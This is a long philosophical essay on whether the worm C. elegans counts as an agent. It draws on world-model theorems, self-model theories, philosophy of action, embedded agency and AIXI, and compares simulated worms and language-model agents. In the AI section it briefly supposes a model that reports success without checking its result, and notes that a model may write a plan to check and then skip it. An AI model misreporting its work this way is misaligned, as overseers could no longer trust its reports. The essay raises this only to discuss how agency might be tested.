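Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem assumes a regulator that could have any of many goals. The regulator must store what it observes before it learns which goal it will have, so it must keep whatever matters to any of them. Neither a heater nor a bacterium has to cope with many different goals.

Richens and colleagues also derive a model from a variety of goals. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and even a policy can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues use a precise definition, in which a world model estimates, for every action and pair of states, the probability $p$ that the action leads from the first state to the second, with a known limit on the error.

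They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state, doesn't choose at random, and accepts goals such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall". The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in such a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each probability $p$, with

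$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.23 if the agent can handle goals of depth 10, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of depth 101.

An observer can extract the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can press a sticky button that opens a door with probability 0.3, a number the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then get at most $r$ openings in ten presses, or raise its right arm and then get more than $r$. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a perfect agent will raise its right arm when $r$ is 2 and its left arm when $r$ is 3. The observer can work out from this switch that the button's probability of opening the door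 is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred presses, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had low average error. Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) had shown earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what in it. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging environment. If two things always change together, an agent can often plan without knowing which causes the other, until somebody interferes with one of them.

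Agents that care only about the next step are exempt. If going left reaches the food more often than going right, an agent that wants food immediately should go left, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. It doesn't need to know the probabilities, so its choice doesn't reveal them. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't narrow down any of the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect.

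The theorem may well not apply to worms. A worm climbing a gradient needs to know only whether the smell has just become stronger or weaker. The theorem also assumes an agent that can pursue arbitrary sequences of goals, and nobody has shown that worms can. It therefore gives no reason to think that worms have a world model, though they may still have one.

Worms also have a limited view of their surroundings and respond variably, but these facts alone wouldn't exempt them from the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that can't see everything and sometimes act at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Oddly, the extension applies even to an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent can pick the more likely of two goals at the start and then move at random until it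 has made enough attempts, and it may succeed without ever detecting that it has.

Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalized. It also fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent can then perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Both qualifications matter for an animal that starves if it takes too long and can respond only to what it senses.

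A world model of this kind includes the consequences of the agent's own actions, and if the states include the agent's position or hunger, it covers those too. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to mark those states as its own. A self-model also has to help the system choose what to do, and Richens and colleagues show only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

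### Inferring one's own actions

Karl Friston and colleagues come closer to a self-model in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023). The paper builds on the free energy principle, which describes persisting things as if they inferred the causes of what they sense. It defines a "particle" as any system with internal states, sensory states through which the outside affects it, and active states through which it affects the outside. In a "strange" particle, the active states don't directly influence the internal states, so the internal states can reflect the particle's actions only through the effects of those actions on its sensory states. An observer can therefore describe the particle as inferring its own actions, and Friston and colleagues think this gives it apparent agency.

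Whether a worm is strange depends on which of its states count as active. It may be strange if these are the states of its muscles, because its neurons detect a contraction only by sensing stretch or some other effect. If the active states are instead those of its motor neurons, the worm isn't strange, because corollary discharge carries motor signals directly to other neurons. It would be odd if having more direct information about its own movements made a worm less of an agent.

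Simpler systems also have this wiring. A thermostat's circuit switches on the boiler and registers the result only through the temperature sensor, so it seems to meet the wiring condition, but few people would say that it works out what it has done. Friston and colleagues could also require richer internal dynamics, but then those dynamics, more than the wiring, would distinguish agents from other systems. And, as with Virgo and colleagues' theorem, showing that an observer can describe a system as making inferences doesn't show that some part of the system represents the system itself.

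### Self-organising and self-governing systems

In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2011), the philosopher Jenann Ismael rejects the idea that central control is always an illusion produced by parts that coordinate themselves. A flock of birds is self-organising because it turns as each bird responds to its neighbours, with no bird directing the rest. A self-governing system, by contrast, gathers information from its parts into a shared picture of its situation and uses that picture to direct them. A ship's crew does this when it plots the ship's position on a chart and steers by it. The self-model has a clear function here, because the crew can't steer by the chart until somebody marks where the ship is.

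The worm seems closer to a flock, which coordinates its movements without a model of itself. The worm's RIC and NSM neurons inhibit each other, which helps keep roaming separate from dwelling without any cell that monitors the whole animal. Some neurons do combine information from several sources, such as RIM, which affects how the worm responds to sugar, odour and temperature. But a neuron that combines signals need not represent the worm itself. The desert ant's estimate of its own position is a much better candidate for a self-representation.

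Ismael's distinction gives a reason to treat self-governing agents as a special kind. It is compatible with self-organising systems having control, as when flocks turn and worms find food. Reserving the word "agent" for self-governing systems would require a further argument.

### Parts and wholes

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, make self-reference part of the definition of agency, but they require something weaker than a self-model. An agent must have what they call a self-referential loop, in which the system compresses many small-scale events into a few large-scale variables that then constrain those events. In *E. coli*, the level of a signalling protein called CheY-P reflects the combined activity of the receptors and controls the rotation of the flagella, the filaments that propel the cell. They don't claim that this involves any new physical force, only that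 the large-scale variables limit what the small parts can do.

The loop must also serve the system's own upkeep rather than a goal that a designer chose. Horibe and Suzuki count bacteria as minimal agents and humans as the fullest ones. They exclude the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that controls the speed of a steam engine, because it works by direct physical coupling and compresses no information. That reason is doubtful, because the angle of the governor's arms compresses the motion of a whole engine into one number. The self-maintenance requirement is a more convincing reason to exclude it. A worm would presumably pass both tests, since its hunger and whether it is roaming or dwelling strongly affect what its individual neurons do.

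Horibe and Suzuki's account differs from the good regulator theorems in its treatment of failure. They think a system anticipates certain states and corrects itself when the actual state differs. The system still has this loop of anticipation and correction when the corrections don't work. A worm starving on a bare plate is regulating itself badly, but it is still an agent.

When *E. coli* gets warmer, it turns down genes that it uses for respiration, apparently in anticipation of a loss of oxygen, which has usually followed warmth. When experimenters reversed this relationship, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between warmth and these genes. Horibe and Suzuki take this to show that the bacterium's own organisation produces the link. But the population revised the link over generations, and an individual cell only inherits it. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent led to a similar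 problem, because an evolving population of worms could meet it even if no single worm ever learned anything.

"Self-referential" here means that a condition of the whole affects the parts that produce it. This resembles self-production, except that this loop governs both what the parts do and whether they last. No part of the system has to represent the whole. The level of CheY-P carries information about the cell's receptors, but it is useful mainly because the receptors carry information about the cell's surroundings.

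### Hostile surroundings

Another argument holds that robust agency in a hostile setting requires the agent to maintain a self distinct from its surroundings. A fixed rule can work well in a stable environment, but an enemy can learn to exploit it. The fungus *Arthrobotrys oligospora* catches nematodes in sticky traps, and Yen-Ping Hsueh and colleagues reported in 2017 that it attracts *C. elegans* with odours that resemble those of food and mates. A worm that always follows such smells will sometimes crawl into a trap and die. On this argument, a robust agent must keep deciding which threats and opportunities deserve its limited time and energy. It can weigh the possible losses only if it has a self that would bear them and that it works to preserve.

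This is a good argument for having something at stake, which a worm already has because it must keep producing its own body. It doesn't yet show that the worm must represent itself. A self-model becomes useful when an opponent predicts what you will do. For example, a poker player who bluffs with every weak hand would do better if they realised that the others had noticed. But even then a self-model may not be necessary. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can exploit a player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability, and that player needs no model of their own habits.

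Natural selection can also supply a defence that the animal doesn't have to understand. Some fungi catch nematodes in rings that tighten when a worm pushes into them. A worm touched near its head normally backs away and stops swinging its head from side to side. Sean Maguire and colleagues found in 2011 that mutants that keep swinging their heads get caught more often. The normal response helps the worm slip out before the ring closes, though nothing suggests that the worm pictures the ring or its own head.

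Injury is a better reason to have a self-model, because it can make an animal's usual movements fail. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body from how it tilted when it moved its joints. When they removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and used it to find a new way of walking, which it could test in simulation before trying it with its legs. But the panther worm *Hofstenia* can find food with half its head missing, and there is no evidence that it first has to work out what it has lost. An animal without a self-model may still recover if its remaining parts go on responding to what they sense, or if it can keep trying movements until one works.

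## Does acting require thinking about oneself?

A system can control its surroundings well without a self-model, but acting may require more than that. Some philosophers argue that acting, at least in the fullest sense, requires thoughts about oneself or one's own intentions. Nobody has found any sign of such thoughts in a worm, so if all agency requires them, the worm is very probably not an agent. But most of these philosophers are describing human action and allow that other animals act in some simpler way.

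### Intentions that refer to themselves

A photographer plans to press the shutter when a heron spreads its wings. Just as the wings open, a car backfires, and she flinches and presses the shutter. She has the picture she wanted, but she didn't take it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a notorious debate about whether an agent's reasons cause the action. People who think they do have to explain why the photographer didn't act intentionally, even though she had her reasons and her finger moved at the right moment.

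Gilbert Harman, in *Practical Reasoning* (1976), and John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), hold that an intention refers to itself. According to Harman, intending to do something means intending to do it because of that very intention. The photographer intended her finger to move because of her intention, but it moved because of the backfire, so she didn't do what she intended. Searle adds that an "intention in action" accompanies the movement, and that its content is roughly "my finger moves because of this intention".

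Searle applies this to everything that acts, not only humans, because he thinks every action involves an intention in action. He attributes mental states to dogs and apes, partly because they are made of similar stuff to us, and he doesn't think they need the concept of an intention. In his view, an intention refers to itself only in the sense that its conditions of satisfaction (what has to happen for it to succeed) include the intention itself. Harman writes more narrowly about practical reasoning, in which someone works out what to do. His claim concerns creatures that form intentions, and it leaves open whether anything can act without an intention.

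Searle compares intentions with orders. If a teacher tells you to leave the room and you were already going, you haven't obeyed, since obeying means leaving because of the order. But the words "leave the room" don't mention the order. Obeying an order can therefore require more than its words mention, and intentions may work the same way. The photographer's intention succeeds only if it moves her finger, but its content might be just "press when the wings open". A two-year-old who reaches for a biscuit presumably intends to get it, and it is hard to believe that the child's intention is partly about intentions.

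Self-reference is a weak requirement if it lies only in the conditions for success. It excludes the worm only if worms have no intentions, and Searle's analysis of intentions can't settle whether they do. We also draw much the same distinction between doing something and merely moving where there is no intention. A robot seems to be doing something when its program raises its arm, but not when a short circuit jerks the arm up.

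### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two people addicted to the same drug. Suppose each wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. One wants the second desire to win, and feels defeated when he takes the drug. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire moves him.

A wanton has desires but no *second-order volitions*, which are desires about which of one's desires should lead to action. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, along with very young children and perhaps some adults. He doesn't deny that wantons act, and he considers those that reason well about how to get what they want to be rational agents, though not persons. His later example of the spider, which guides its own legs without reflecting on anything, fits this view.

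A worm at a ring of sugar resembles the wanton addict in that nothing suggests it cares which of two opposing pulls prevails, though hunger changes which one does. Whether the worm is a wanton depends on whether these pulls are desires. If they aren't, it falls below even Frankfurt's lowest category because it has no desires, rather than because it has no thoughts about them.

Even for people, second-order volitions may not play the role Frankfurt gives them. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is only another desire. Someone could be as indifferent to whether it wins as the wanton is to which of his ordinary desires wins, and the same objection would apply to a third level.

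### Understanding oneself and constituting oneself

David Velleman thinks the usual explanation of action leaves the agent out. According to that explanation, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke sharper and sharper replies, and the two part in anger. Velleman later realises that his grievances had hardened before the meeting into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve made his replies hurtful. His own motives caused and even explain what he said, but it seems to him that his resentment produced the words without his taking part.

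Velleman therefore looks for a motive that could play the agent's role. In this paper, that motive is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he emphasises the desire to understand what one is doing. If you are walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly can't think why, you stop until you remember. Velleman takes this to show that we ordinarily do only what we can make sense of, so an action expresses the agent's understanding of himself.

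This is a theory of what Velleman calls full-blooded human action. He accepts that behaviour can be purposeful without being action of this kind, as in the quarrel. A worm never stops crawling because it has forgotten why, but on Velleman's account this only means that it doesn't act as people do at their most deliberate.

Christine Korsgaard makes a similar-sounding claim in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She argues that an action must come from the agent as a whole and not from some force inside the agent. A frightened person can notice the fear and ask whether it is a good reason to run. By deciding such questions on principle, people unify themselves and make their actions their own. In this sense, a person constitutes herself by acting.

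Korsgaard says that other animals act, as people do. Their instincts determine what they respond to and how, as principles do for us. When an animal's instincts produce a movement, guided by the animal's perception of its surroundings, that movement belongs to the animal. Animals also constitute themselves, because a living thing is always making itself into what it is. A giraffe, for example, eats leaves and turns them into its own body. This is very close to self-production, which a worm also has.

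Korsgaard also allows that self-consciousness comes in degrees. In her lectures *Fellow Creatures* (2004), she suggests that a tiger who stays downwind of her prey is locating herself in relation to it, which would be a rudimentary kind of self-consciousness. In the terms used here, the tiger has a self-model, as the desert ant seems to. Korsgaard thinks humans differ because we are also aware of *why* we are inclined to act and can ask whether we should. On her view, whether the worm acts depends on whether its response to a smell is enough like perception, not on whether it can think about itself.

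### Information that never concerns anyone else

Someone could still argue that a creature can't protect itself unless it registers that *it* is the one in danger. People often need a thought like this. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He already knew that somebody was making a mess, but he dealt with his own bag only when he thought "I am making a mess". *Perry on Self-Knowledge* (Van Leeuwen, 2012) gives another example, in which an airport loudspeaker calls John Perry to a counter and a man walks over. Everyone else in the hall can hear the same announcement and stay put, so the man must believe that he is John Perry.

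In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry argues that information can concern something without representing it. When someone looks out of a window and says "It's raining", the remark is true or false depending on the weather there, but none of its words name the place. Perry imagines people who never travel and never hear from anywhere else. They don't need to say where it is raining, because their talk about the weather only concerns one place. Similarly, a creature doesn't need to represent itself to use information that never concerns anyone else.

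We can apply this to a worm that withdraws from a touch. An experimenter strokes the worm near its head with an eyebrow hair, the traditional tool for this test. Touch neurons in the front half of the body respond, and the worm backs away. If the experimenter strokes it near the tail, other touch neurons respond, and the worm moves forward. Leaving out the times when it doesn't respond, the worm's policy is

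$$\pi(\text{head}) = \text{back up}, \qquad \pi(\text{tail}) = \text{go forward}.$$

A full description of the touch would also include which worm the experimenter stroked, but the policy doesn't take this as an input. The neurons respond to pressure on the body that contains them, and they affect the muscles of that same body. The touch is always on the worm's own body, so the worm doesn't have to register whose body was touched, only where, because the location varies.

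Now suppose that an experimenter could connect two worms so that a touch on either one's head excited the same neurons in both. Backing up would protect the worm that was touched and waste the other's time. To respond well, each worm would need something that marked whose head it was, and a policy with two inputs:

$$\pi(\text{self},\text{head}) = \text{back up}, \qquad \pi(\text{other},\text{head}) = \text{carry on}.$$

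This is more like the airport, where many people hear the announcement and each has to work out whether it is for them. An ordinary worm is not in this position when something touches it.

*Self-concernment without self-reference* defends a related view against the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who argues for a primitive kind of self-representation that doesn't require concepts. The paper argues that there is no compelling reason to posit this, and that we can instead treat a creature's experience as having "selfless" content, which is true or false only relative to the creature that has it. The worm's content, if it has any, would be something like "touched near the head". This can be true relative to one worm and false relative to its neighbour, although nothing in it refers to either worm.

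Some of what a worm senses doesn't meet Perry's condition. Carbon dioxide can come from the worm itself or from another animal, so the signal doesn't always concern the same source. But the worm seems to cope by weakening the signal during reversals, which doesn't require it to represent itself either. Perry's argument shows only that withdrawing from a touch is no evidence that worms have thoughts about themselves, not that they have none.

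His argument is weaker for an agent that compares its own situation with other people's, or that asks whether its fear is a good reason to run. It is weakest for an agent that tries to reason about the whole world, because that world includes the agent.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

Mathematical theories of rational choice usually treat the agent as separate from the problem it is solving. A chess program, for example, evaluates moves on a board that doesn't contain the program. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ask what changes when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't store a complete model of the world. To predict what will happen, it may also have to predict its own actions.

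In one example, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program, and it chooses by looking for proofs about how much money it would get in each case. It should take the $10. But in ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true simply because the agent doesn't take the $10.

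This could mislead the agent if it proved such a statement before choosing. Let $P$ be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." Suppose that the agent will take the $5 if it finds a proof of $P$, and that no other proof settles the matter first. If there is a proof of $P$, the agent finds it, takes the $5 and gets $5. Both halves of $P$ are then true, the second because the agent didn't take the $10. The agent can work this out from its own program, so it can prove

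$$\Box P \rightarrow P,$$

where $\Box P$ means that there is a proof of $P$. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a logical system of the usual kind that can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ can also prove $P$. The agent therefore proves $P$ and takes the $5. It hasn't made a mistake in logic, and $P$ really is true, but only because the agent acted on the proof.

The agent is literally thinking about itself here, since it is proving things about its own choice, and this reasoning causes its mistake. An agent that took the larger bill without reasoning about its own program would get $10. A worm is embedded in its world too, as every physical agent is, but Demski and Garrabrant's puzzle arises only for an agent that reasons about what it will do. The puzzle therefore shows that agents that think about themselves need a better way to think about actions they won't take, not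 that all agents must think about themselves.

### An ideal agent without a model of itself

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a standard mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and gets as much reward from it as possible. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. Each program receives AIXI's actions as input, and its output is what AIXI would observe and how much reward it would get. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit its history so far. It then follows the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

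$$V(\pi) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,R(q,\pi).$$

Here $q$ is one of the remaining programs, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $R(q,\pi)$ is the total reward the policy would collect if $q$ were the environment. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

The policy acts on $q$ and is never part of it. AIXI considers how the environment would respond to each action, but it treats its own choice of action as coming from outside. It also couldn't include itself among its hypotheses, because each hypothesis is a program that a computer could run, and no computer could carry out AIXI's own calculation, which covers infinitely many programs. So none of its hypotheses can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI.

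AIXI could still learn a lot about a body, for example that one of its arms is slow to respond. But it cannot represent the possibility that its own calculation will stop, because in every hypothesis the environment keeps receiving AIXI's actions and sending back observations. Researchers call this the anvil problem, because a machine that approximated AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happened. At best it could predict that the rewards would stop, and it would have no earlier experience of being destroyed to learn from.

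Natural selection has made worms avoid trying at least some things that would kill them, such as crawling into concentrated sugar. A worm apparently does this without working out that it could die.

If AIXI is an agent, then agency doesn't require a self-model, let alone self-directed thought. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that AIXI is an agent, since it does nothing to keep itself going. But this objection doesn't support the view that agents must think about themselves, because Barandiaran and colleagues don't require that either.

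In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein defined an ideal agent that does appear in its own hypotheses. They used a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It sometimes answers at random, which prevents contradictions. Agents with access to it can consider worlds that contain agents like themselves, which matters when they have to predict one another.

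### Does *E. coli* differ in kind from a person?

John Wentworth's post *The Plan* (2021) lists questions that he thinks researchers don't yet know how to approach, including whether *E. coli* is an agent and whether it has a world model or any goal. He says that researchers are fundamentally confused about agency, a claim that Wyeth later disputed in *We are confused about agency*. Wentworth also criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, for studying agents that reason using proofs, like the one with the two bills. He writes that nobody who wanted to know how *E. coli* makes decisions would start by studying such agents.

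Garrabrant replied in the comments that MIRI had been interested in agency in general all along. He thought its researchers had used proof systems because they could say something about them. As far as he remembered, *Embedded Agency* hadn't mentioned AI before an editor worked on it. He suggested that he and Wentworth might disagree about how central reflection, or self-reference, is to agency, and that it might be important to distinguish *E. coli* from humans by how reflective they are.

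Wentworth thought that seemed right, but he expected reflection to be much easier to analyse once researchers understood the parts of agency that don't involve it. He also expected that we could understand the agency of *E. coli* without fully understanding human agency, but not the other way round.

Garrabrant agreed about this asymmetry but was unsure whether the bacterium is *qualitatively* different from a human. He wrote that its behaviour fits the model of a process that searches for actions that would be good if that same process produced them. This model involves some reflection, because the process has to take account of its own output. But the bacterium's mechanism doesn't work this way. Garrabrant felt that the mechanism matters more, but that researchers are much closer to defining agency by behaviour than by mechanism.

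Wentworth answered that the fitness functions of *E. coli* and humans, which measure what natural selection favours, both contain some reflection. He saw a qualitative difference in that a human's world model also contains an explicit self-model.

Wentworth doesn't explain in the exchange how a fitness function can be reflective, but tumbling may show one way. A rule for when to tumble spreads if the cells that follow it leave more descendants than other cells do, and those descendants inherit the rule. So whether a rule is good depends on what happens when cells have that very rule. The cell doesn't have to represent the rule, its descendants or itself. This resembles the weaker reading of Searle, on which an intention succeeds only if that very intention causes the act, whether or not this is part of its content. In both cases, the standard for success is self-referential, even if none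 of the system's thoughts are.

By Wentworth's test, a worm differs in kind from a human unless it has an explicit self-model, and no experiment has yet found one. But he doesn't use the test to decide what counts as an agent. He leaves open whether *E. coli* is an agent, and he wants a single theory to cover bacteria, cats, markets and people. If that theory counted *E. coli* as an agent, the self-model would distinguish human agents from bacterial ones, and lacking a self-model would not disqualify the worm.

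## Do simulated worms and AI systems meet the same criteria?

A simulated worm could share the real worm's wiring and movements without needing food, so it would help show which criteria for agency depend on being alive. Nobody has built a complete one. OpenWorm, an open-science project, set out to simulate the animal's nervous system down to the ion channels in its neurons. Li (2024), in *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems*, judges that OpenWorm has made little progress in explaining how that nervous system works, and that newer models at best reproduce short-term responses to stimuli. Later in 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which connects a simulated brain to a simulated body and environment.

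One obstacle is a lack of measurements, since a modeller needs to know how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds, as well as the wiring. Li also thinks that modellers have often aimed at the wrong thing. A program that does what a worm does needn't crawl or lay eggs, but it should

- run without anyone's help,
- seek rewards,
- cope with changes to its surroundings and its own body,
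- switch between tasks, and
- do all this through local interactions between its parts.

In 2024, Li knew of no program with all five features, although virtually every animal has them. The first four are plausible signs of agency. The fifth concerns how nervous systems are built, and it isn't clear why a system with a central processor couldn't act.

Suppose someone built a complete simulation of a worm, and it crossed a ring of simulated sugar exactly when a real worm would have crossed a real one. The simulated worm would do as well as the animal on any purely behavioural test, including whether it changes its policy when the effects of its actions change. It would do much worse on self-maintenance. Its energy level would be a number, and the program might remove the worm from the screen when that number reached zero, but the computer would be in the same condition as before.

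### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A simulation can also move like an animal for reasons that have little to do with the animal. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used each neuron's chemical signals to decide whether it excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to.

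The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, regardless of whether a neuron detects touch or smell in a real worm. A separate artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. The researchers trained only this network, rewarding it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

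The fly walked realistically, with well-coordinated legs, but Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The worm's wiring only provided activity rich enough for the trained network to use. Brunton and colleagues think a network with random connections would have worked equally well.

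The paper on the simulated fly doesn't discuss agency, but its result is a reason not to infer agency from lifelike movement, because most of the criteria concern what a movement depends on. A real worm crosses a ring of sugar more readily when it is hungry, whereas the simulated fly has no hunger to affect where it walks. Its training rewarded it only for reproducing recorded leg movements, so it isn't walking toward anything.

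The result also suggests a check on more serious worm simulations. If a simulated worm crawls just as well after the connections between its neurons are shuffled, the wiring doesn't explain the crawling. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each behaviour, because even in a simulation that passed it for crawling, something other than the wiring might produce the worm's hunger or choice of food.

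### Who is moving the worm?

In Li's own experiments, an artificial controller acted on real worms. Chosen neurons in the worms responded to light, and a reinforcement-learning program controlled the light. Such a program tries different outputs, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time.

The program learned to steer worms to a target. It found suitable strategies for different sets of neurons, even when they affected the worm's behaviour very differently. Li also used the system to make worms better at finding food, and reports that worms under its control could correct errors and cope with new situations.

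When a program steers a worm with flashes of light, the worm's own circuits turn each flash into a coordinated movement. The program and worm are therefore more like a rider and horse than like the boy and spider in Harry Frankfurt's example, where the boy moves the spider's legs with strings. The rider decides to go to the barn, and the horse decides where to put its feet. The horse is the one that steps over a root on the way, but going to the barn is at least partly the rider's action.

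By the same reasoning, the worm crawls, but the program, or the person who chose the target, directs it there. This holds even if the target is food. Reaching food serves the worm's own norm, but being warmed by its mother also serves a kitten's norm, and Barandiaran and colleagues don't count being warmed as something the kitten does.

How much the worm contributes to its own movement may depend on which neurons the light activates. Kumar and colleagues found that turning weakens the effect of activating the touch neurons, but not of activating AVA. A program that steered through the touch neurons would have to account for what the worm was doing, while one that used AVA could largely ignore it and would come closer to controlling the movement by itself.

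### A language model, alone and in a loop

AI systems that people call agents usually contain a language model, a large network whose basic training teaches it to predict the next word of a text. To make it write, a program adds the predicted word to the text and runs the model again. A bare model only produces text in this way. Developers can also put the model in a loop, where a program carries out the commands it writes, such as searching the web or editing a file, and feeds the results back to it. The program may save notes for later and keep going until the model writes that the task is finished.

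For AI researchers, the loop often makes the difference. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes three minimum requirements:

1. The system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way.
2. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps.
3. It must keep a record of the state of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

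A basic chatbot fails the first requirement, and a model that keeps no memory fails the third. A model that spends an afternoon repairing a program, testing each change and keeping notes, seems to meet all three. The worm has a weaker case, because nobody has shown that it plans several steps ahead. But Bent isn't trying to settle the philosophical question of agency, and uses the word "agenticness" to keep these requirements separate from it.

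Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, do address the philosophical question, and they don't require an agent to be alive or conscious. For them, an agent is a system that some things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does must always depend on its surroundings, the range of things it can do, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions and goals must in turn affect all three.

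Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that requiring an individual history excludes single-celled organisms, because their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are. A worm comes closer to meeting this requirement, since two genetically identical worms will head for different temperatures if they grew up at different temperatures. A bare language model has learned a great deal, but every copy has learned the same things and keeps no memory of its last conversation.

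In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models weren't yet agents. They thought developers might create agents by combining two existing designs, one for simulated characters with memories and one for a language model with tools for scientific research. Many systems now have both memory and tools. Whether they meet the proposed threshold depends on whether their goals also come to reflect their own histories, and saving notes to a file doesn't guarantee that.

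Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, points out that these systems typically need a request, an event or a schedule to start them, however sophisticated their behaviour is afterwards. A worm leaves a patch of food without any such prompt. Engineers could reduce this difference by having a timer run the model every minute to check whether anything needs doing. A timer in the worm's gut also triggers one of its regular movements, so starting on a schedule can't by itself disqualify a system as an agent.

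Ferreira thinks the harder problem is judging whether to act at all. In his example, a personal assistant notices a warning from a computer system at work, several messages about a school event and a health alert within a short time, and has to decide which justifies an interruption. A worm faces a simpler version of this problem when food, danger and illness all affect what it does next. But Ferreira doesn't require every agent to have this ability, so a system that acts only when told can still meet his minimum criteria for agency.

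### Goals, feedback and changed effects

Tomasello's criteria of pursuing goals, making informed decisions and monitoring the results fit the loop better than the bare model. A model repairing a program has a goal in its instructions. It runs a test, compares the result with what the instructions call for, and changes the program if the two don't match. If the first repair fails, it can try a different one. The bare model gets no feedback about what happened after it produced a word.

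A written plan is weak evidence that the system meets these criteria. A language model can write "I will check the result before continuing" because such sentences are common in its training data, and then continue without checking. A record of which commands it ran and what it did after each result is much better evidence. Biologists also rely on records of behavior when they study worms, since worms can't describe their plans.

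Tomasello argues that people who want to make AI more human-like could learn from the evolution of natural agents, in which language came late. Developers train language models on language first and add tools and tasks later. The result may still be an agent, since engineers needn't follow evolution's order. But a system that talks like a person may lack forms of control that a lizard has, so fluent conversation is a poor guide to where it belongs on Tomasello's ladder.

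The loop also matters for Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose a model is told to empty a folder, and an engineer secretly alters the delete command so that it copies files instead. The model runs the command, lists the folder's contents and finds that the number of files has doubled. If it then tries another command, it has adapted after a single observation, whereas a worm takes hours to start avoiding a smell that has become associated with illness.

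To apply the control, the engineer could make the folder end up the same whichever command the model runs, and then alter the commands again. If the model's choice still changed, the command's effect on the folder couldn't be the reason. A real system might fail either part of this test, for example by continuing to run the altered command or by reporting success without checking the result.

The bare model does worse for a more basic reason. Its original training gives it a better score when it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next, and cannot take into account any change in how readers respond to its predictions. A defender could say that the model and its training process together form an agent but, as with the worm and its ancestors, that claim would no longer be about the individual system.

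### Does an agent have to make itself?

No current language model maintains itself, whether or not it runs in a loop. Its activity doesn't produce the chips it runs on, and a wrong answer doesn't wear them out. If nobody uses the model for a month, its weights stay the same, whereas a worm that does nothing for a month will be dead unless it has entered the dauer state.

Xabier Barandiaran's conditions for agency require an individual with norms of its own. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), he and Lola Almendros conclude that language models aren't autonomous agents. They describe the models as automata that can hold a conversation and transform the agency of the people who use them.

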